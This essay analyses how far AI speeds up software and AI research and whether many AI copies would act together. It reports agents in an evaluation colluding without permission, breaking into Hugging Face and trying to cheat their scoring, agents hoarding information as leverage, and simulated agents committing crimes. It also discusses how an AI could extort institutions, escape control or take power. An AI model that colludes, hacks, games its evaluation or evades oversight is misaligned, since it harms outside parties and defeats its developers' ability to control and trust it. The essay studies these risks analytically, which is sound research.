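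A simplified version of their model shows what 0.25 means. *A* is the amount of code AI supplies, and *H* is the human effort spent turning it into a product. Both start at 1 and have equal weights, so output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). If *H* stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. This limit is lower than the twofold one in the first row of the table above because Amdahl's law assumes people spend the time they save on the slow steps, whereas here *H* stays fixed. In the full model, each stage's output is an input to the next, so the gain shrinks at every stage.

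### Software developers and firms

Demirer and colleagues tested this prediction on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier. The tools included software that completes a line of code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete whole jobs unsupervised.

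| Stage of software production | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The study also covered four large app marketplaces, where new apps have multiplied since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps never find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether this is because the additional apps are poor or because users take time to discover them.

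The pattern fits the weak-link account well, but the top of the table probably exaggerates it. AI tools tend to write more lines than a person would for the same function, so some of the 17-fold increase would never have become a product. The study also measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. It leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a serious gap because a company may get much of its benefit from AI through such software.

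A study of one such company found larger gains, but they took months to arrive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A developer's merged pull requests rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising with use. The number per engineer approached double in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the average pull request got larger, so developers weren't just cutting the same work into smaller pieces.

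He and colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper bound than to an average, because the firm was keen on AI tools from the start and put no limit on spending on them. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and the most eager adopters were already the most productive. The researchers allowed for this by comparing each developer with their own earlier record, but with stricter controls for changes over time that affected everyone, the gain at observed levels of use was 1.5 times. The study doesn't measure what customers received, and the firm's target gave developers a reason to submit more pull requests, even unneeded ones.

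The consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings was unchanged at 37%. This share is a poor measure of speed, because it would stay the same even if those firms' gains grew tenfold. But it suggests that at most firms, savings on particular tasks haven't yet reached the accounts, or managers can't tell whether they have.

### AI research

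AI research is the most important case, because faster research could improve the systems themselves. Naam points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Both figures come from OpenAI's September report on its own research, but they measure different things. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, the 124-fold figure is how much the typical research employee's output has grown since December. OpenAI counted experiments per active experimenter, which leaves out staff who ran none.

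OpenAI also writes that the typical researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay. If the price of a token hadn't changed, a 124-fold rise would imply a starting point of about $5 a day. Use that starts so low can grow many times over without much effect on the work. The number of experiments is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period and would have allowed more of them even without agents. But if each experiment got better, the count understates the gain.

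Comparing agents' working time with the models' progress avoids some of these problems. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that agents at OpenAI went from doing 0.5 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day to doing 5.7. By the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. So agents did about eleven times as much work per researcher, while progress was about 17% faster. However, total agent time at OpenAI passed total human time only in June 2026, and the figures may not yet include models that researchers improved over the summer.

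The evidence from Anthropic points to a bigger effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models now improve at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). Staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive.

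Amdahl's law can reconcile these two numbers. If AI made part of the work 12 times faster and the whole 1.9 times faster, that part took up about 52% of the original time. Speeding up the same part without limit would then make the whole only 2.1 times as fast as it was originally. A few months earlier, employees had reported that Claude Mythos 5 made them 6 times faster. By the same formula, going from 6 times to 12 times raises the overall pace by only about 8%.

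The productivity reports are the weakest part of this calculation. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, though the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. OpenAI got a more modest estimate by asking 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer, according to OpenAI's November update, was 40% of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60% with agents could do as much as the whole team without them, the agents make people about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, but the result is much closer to METR's measured 1.9 than to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported.

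METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

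A faster pace also doesn't mean that AI progress can sustain itself. For that, each improvement has to make the next one easier by at least as much as the remaining problems get harder. Tom Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were so far too weak for this. METR's later report shows a stronger effect of AI on research, but not a self-sustaining loop. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more research spending than the one before. If that continues, money and chips could become the bottleneck even if agents do all the thinking.

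### Whether AI can remove the bottlenecks

People who expect rapid change reply that AI can learn to do many of the slow steps too. In Amdahl's terms, this raises *f* as well as *s*. If a project is 80% thinking and AI does that part ten times faster, the whole project runs 3.6 times as fast. Another tenfold gain in thinking speed raises this to 4.8. Automating most of the remaining steps instead, at the original tenfold speedup, raises *f* to 95% and the overall speedup to 6.9.

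He and colleagues saw something like this happen. When developers began to submit more code, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human reviewers did. The share of changes that developers later had to undo or fix stayed flat. The company had found a way around its slowest step in less than a year.

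OpenAI reports smaller examples from its own research teams. Several held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell this year as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers now test some experimental tools in one day instead of several, according to TechRadar. But OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

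Choosing what to work on may be one of those tasks. iXBT reports that OpenAI's specialists still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some on the pretraining side developed ideas together with agents. One of them said he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure how long this would last. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, expects this advantage to end soon. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that current systems are good at, in which anyone persistent enough to try everything can make many easy discoveries. The comparison seems strong for ideas that a small experiment can test in an hour, but weaker for ideas that can only be tested in a training run that takes months and a large part of a company's chips.

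Organisations can also remove a bottleneck by giving up the protection it provided. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the remaining human review increasingly consisted of approvals without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses 224 organisations that publish AI research code. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that has hardly changed since early 2024. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% before such agents existed to below 30%.

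Those rates cover only open-source projects and only the AI use that leaves traces, so the true figures could differ a good deal. Some of the lost review may have been a formality. But if it did catch serious mistakes, losing it would improve the output figures at once, and the damage would come later, perhaps years later. The flat rate of repairs at He and colleagues' company is reassuring about the months they observed, but it can't rule out later damage.

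A different explanation for the small effects so far is that extra intelligence is worth less than people expected. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* compares this idea with the view of the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames poor governance and other frictions. If friction is the problem, a country that approved drug trials in a week instead of a year should see a burst of new medicines. If intelligence has diminishing returns, most of the extra trials would fail, because the AI-designed drugs would be little better than the old ones. Neither reform nor intelligence would do much to shorten the months that patients need to respond, if Kelly is right.

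### Routes to power with few slow steps

All these measurements concern useful output, and a system could gain power without producing any. A finished product usually needs every step to go right, so its worst step limits it. But an attacker breaking into a computer needs only one weakness, so the best of many attempts determines the result. The attacker also faces almost none of the waiting that slows down a drug trial or a product launch.

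Amdahl's law may even favour the attacker, because slow steps can take up more of the defenders' work. Suppose a break-in and the response to it each take skilled people 100 hours. The attackers spend 95 hours reading code and testing weaknesses, and 5 waiting for somebody to open a file. The defenders spend 50 hours on analysis, and the rest getting permission to take services offline and installing fixes on thousands of machines. If AI makes both sides' analysis ten times faster, the attack takes 14.5 hours and the response takes 55, so the attackers finish in about a quarter of the defenders' time.

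These numbers are invented. Defenders can also do some of the slow work in advance. For example, a bank can authorise its software to freeze a suspicious account without asking anyone, which reduces that part of the response to seconds. But the software will sometimes freeze the wrong account, so banks and hospitals will probably keep a person in many of these decisions. Where they do, an attacker has the hour or the day that the person takes to respond.

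Persuasion is slower, because people read and reply at their own speed. But copies of an AI system can talk to a million people at once, so reaching a million takes little longer than reaching one. A scammer can get a password or a payment in an afternoon. Changing who governs a country takes much longer, because elections and appointments happen on fixed dates and the people involved talk to one another in between.

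Keeping what an attack has won takes even longer. An agent that has hijacked a company's servers still needs somebody to pay the electricity bill and replace failed parts. An agent that has stolen money can spend some of it on rented computing within minutes, but to get its own chips or robots it must rely on suppliers whose factories take years to build. Opponents also learn from each attack. Dominance therefore depends on far more slow steps than a break-in does. The developers sped up one stage of their work and then had to wait for the next, which gives some idea of how long dominance would take.

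Extortion avoids some of these steps. Criminals who lock a hospital's records can extract a payment within days, without owning any machines, because the hospital can't wait. An AI system that threatened many such institutions at once could get concessions quickly, and would keep its leverage over each one until the staff restored their records from a copy the system couldn't reach.

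## Whether many copies act together for ends of their own

Threatening many hospitals at once would take many copies working towards the same end. Karnofsky's argument about 300 million AIs assumes they would. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, goes further. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best models, about ten minds would get to decide almost everything. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) reprints a milder prediction by Dwarkesh Patel that companies staffed entirely by AIs will coordinate in ways human companies can't. If copies instead work towards different ends, their number is a poor guide to their power.

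### What copies of one model share

Copies of a model share its weights, but each copy gets its task from its own instructions. For example, a chess program that plays against itself picks moves to beat an opponent with identical weights.

Copies of a model can have identical values without sharing a goal. If training left a model with a strong tendency to seek a high score on whatever it was working on, each of a thousand copies would pursue its own score and help the others only when that served its own. If training instead left the model trying to get a particular law passed, all thousand copies would share that goal.

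Copies also start without a joint plan. If they can't exchange messages, they can sometimes coordinate by predicting one another, since each can ask itself where a copy like it would go to meet. But being alike also makes it harder to divide up work. If a hundred copies each pick one of a hundred rooms at random to search, they will search about 63 rooms in total, but only one if they all reason their way to the same choice.

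Copies that can talk to each other may find it easier to agree, because they use words in the same way and can predict each other well. Some decision theorists also use the prisoner's dilemma to argue that copies have reason to cooperate. Two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* on average and betraying earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*). Cooperating is better once *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, and two copies with the same instructions might well match more often than that. Other decision theorists reject the calculation because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Either way, people have to find out by experiment how models actually behave.

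### Ten copies told to help one another

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, set up a game for groups of ten agents that all ran the same model. The researchers divided a hundred pieces of information among the agents. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four particular pieces, most of which other agents held. Over 20 rounds, agents could ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

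A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted promptly finished 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents finished 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4's 65%, o3-mini's 50% and o3's only 17%, although o3 is generally more capable than o3-mini.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3's agents reached 95% of the program's score, so they could clearly play the game. When a program made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them, they reached 15% because they were holding information back. About 39% of the agents' private notes used language about withholding or leverage. In one, an agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the game involved no trading. When the researchers paid senders a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece of information they shared, o3's output nearly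 tripled.

The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. Its groups reached 50% when the agents made their own requests but only 17% when a program made them, and withholding alone doesn't explain why more requests led to fewer finished tasks. The headline claim that capability doesn't predict cooperation is also weaker than it sounds, because the correlation of 0.16 is based on eight models and has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +0.8.

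The researchers then doubled the groups to twenty agents.

| Model | Tasks finished by 10 agents | Tasks finished by 20 agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 1.8 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 1.5 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 1.0 |
| Simple program | 204 | 400 | 2.0 |

Going from ten to twenty agents seems to have reduced efficiency only mildly. Yadav and colleagues report steep falls, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, but their figures for ten and twenty agents seem to measure different things. The ten-agent figures are the share of tasks that agents submitted once they had everything they needed. The twenty-agent figures equal the number of finished tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that twenty agents could finish. Measured the second way in both cases, efficiency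 fell only from 80.5% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 51.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. These losses correspond to an exponent of about 0.86 on Naam's ladder, though a game made of many small separate jobs should suit large groups.

The models date from 2025, and OpenAI has since begun to train its models alongside other agents. The game also showed every agent a board with the others' revenue, which may have made it look like a contest. Still, ten copies of o3 bargained with one another even though they had been told to cooperate. Whether copies helped each other depended on the model's tendencies and on small incentives that the people running the game could change.

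### Agreement without correction

Copies that agree too readily can fail to correct each other's errors. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, gave 5,760 invented credit applications to four agents running on the same model. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one arrangement, they judged each application one after another, and the last agent decided. With the smallest model, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion weights or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors.

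Bajaj and colleagues conclude that later agents adopt the first agent's judgment unchanged. That may be right, but copies of one model would often reach the same verdict separately, mistakes included, so agreement alone doesn't show that the later agents deferred. The researchers also claim that the order of the agents matters at least as much in larger models, but in their results, changing the order moved the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points with small models and about 21 with large ones. They tested only openly available models with at most 72 billion weights, on one kind of decision.

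If frontier models behave similarly, a group of copies could quickly adopt whatever one of them proposed. That would help the group act together, but it would also spread one copy's mistake to the rest.

### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment by the company Emergence AI. The company built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and gave its ten agents lasting memories, jobs such as engineer or conflict mediator, and over 120 tools. Agents could pass laws with a 70% vote. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the tools made some of these possible. The town as a whole had no goal, and each agent had to earn energy to survive. The company ran five such towns side by side for 15 days, four with a single model each and the fifth with a mix of those models.

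| Model behind the agents | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days because they neglected to earn energy |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died |

Each town of copies had a recognisable character, and Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports that the overall pattern was the same each time the company repeated the experiment. But copies with the same character didn't always cooperate. The Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in a town populated only by Gemini copies. Claude's agents cooperated much better, perhaps too well, since they voted in favour 98% of the time. Yet some Claude agents in the mixed town committed crimes, so a copy's behaviour also depended on which agents it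 lived among.

The crime figures come from a single run that the company chose as representative, and the company makes no causal claims about the models. The agents may also have treated arson in a simulated town as part of a game, so the results are weak evidence about what they would do with real property.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents cooperating without permission happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scoring them. Many of the agents' runs stopped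 early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Companies disclosed other cases in 2026. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of the company's own systems after 13 July. One of OpenAI's models got limited internet access in September, and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests.

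The test itself gave the agents a common interest. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so a method of cheating that worked on every task would have helped them all. But some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores and would mainly inform the others. Some looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to take part. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments posted on the message board while it was active.

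Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, although agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. At least one refused. METR attributes the high rate to a belief that the research would be useful and a general tendency to help "peers". Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So cooperation didn't require identical weights, though the two models came from one company and probably had similar training.

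The cooperation was also less effective than you would expect from the numbers. Within hours, agents had found a way to cheat that would have worked. But they wrongly believed that a checker would read their records and reject the cheat, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never switched on. By 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scoring. The mistaken belief had spread through the whole group, much as a first judgment spread through Bajaj's committees.

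METR and its colleagues spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation and had AI agents read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. A commenter on a forum posting of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called those terms extremely restrictive and argued that accident investigators should have independent access.

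### What people made of it

Patel's essay about the incident, "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations", compares the agent that started the message board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, finds this too dramatic and would prefer the style of a crash report. He mainly blames a lack of ordinary engineering. He thinks the agents should not have been able to alter the records of their own actions, and that somebody should have been watching their network traffic.

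In an essay written with AI assistance, Venkatesh Rao rejects both the civilisation story and the opposite conclusion that this was just another security failure. He thinks people who recognise a familiar kind of story tend to fill in the rest of it. An agent that uses up its budget on an experiment for later agents does resemble a person making a sacrifice, but the resemblance is not evidence of loyalty or courage. Rao thinks the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown they invented a final goal of their own.

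That separation seems right. Haldar's engineering explanation accounts for how the agents could do so much damage, but not for why hundreds of them worked together once they could. Rao also cautions that the cooperation doesn't prove Mowshowitz's suggestion that the agents reasoned like players in a prisoner's dilemma who know they face a copy. Habits of teamwork from training, a general tendency to be helpful, or reciprocity could have produced the same behaviour.

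Rao proposes fixing the security mistakes, giving a large group of agents difficult separate tasks and a safe way to share messages, and seeing whether the same organisation appears. He would also vary whether the agents believe the others are copies of themselves. If they organised just as well when they believed the others were not copies, the idea that copies have a special bond would lose much of its support.

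One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". That judgment doesn't depend on the agents having acted as a civilisation, since agents can do serious harm without a goal of their own.

### The incident under each of the four views

The attack gives some support to the view that numbers only multiply ability, because the agents were already good at hacking and having hundreds of them let the group try many routes at once. But numbers may have added more than that. An agent that ends its own run to see how that affects the scoring can't read the result, so another agent has to use it. METR thinks that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones. But METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much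 distracted the agents. A fair test would give the same number of agents the same tasks and keep them apart.

Someone who holds the threshold view would point to the checker that didn't exist. Agents able to break into a well-known company spent days on work that relied on an assumption none of them managed to test properly. People make such mistakes too, but a generally competent group should have doubted the assumption sooner when so much of its work depended on it.

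On the too-early view, the important figure is how long the agents kept their access. They got deep into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Those two days or so are a baseline for later break-ins, including any by the more capable swarm that Amodei warned about.

The agents kept nothing at Hugging Face, and the companies later paused some of their work, which supports the view that people hold the power. How the attack was stopped supports that view less. Hugging Face, the victim, shut the agents out six days before OpenAI, which was running them, noticed anything unusual. The people who could have ended the agents' runs at any time didn't know for days that there was a reason to.

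The agents' aim also limited what they could gain, because a system trying to pass a test has little use for a stolen server after the test is over. The agents chose their own methods, including criminal ones, but the aim came from the test.

### What would show independent power

Agents would show independent power if their developer ended every run it knew of and they kept running on machines that the owners tried and failed to recover. A few days would not be enough, since ordinary criminals often go unnoticed for longer. If the agents were still running after six months and renting new machines with money they controlled, nobody could easily take away their resources. Investigators would also have to rule out a human partner, because if a criminal gang paid the bills and gave the orders, the power would belong to the gang.

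The agents in July had similar tasks, so it is unsurprising that they had similar goals. It would be evidence of a shared purpose, and far more worrying, if copies doing unrelated work for different customers, such as preparing a tax return and translating a manual, began diverting effort to the same project, which no customer had asked for.

A developer could safely test whether copies act together for ends of their own by giving a thousand of them unrelated jobs in a simulation and a way to exchange messages. If the copies only traded tips about their own jobs, or ignored each other, arguments that treat a million copies as one mind would look weak. If they began to pool their budgets to get more computing power for the group, and did so again when the jobs and instructions changed, Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would work together would have experimental support.
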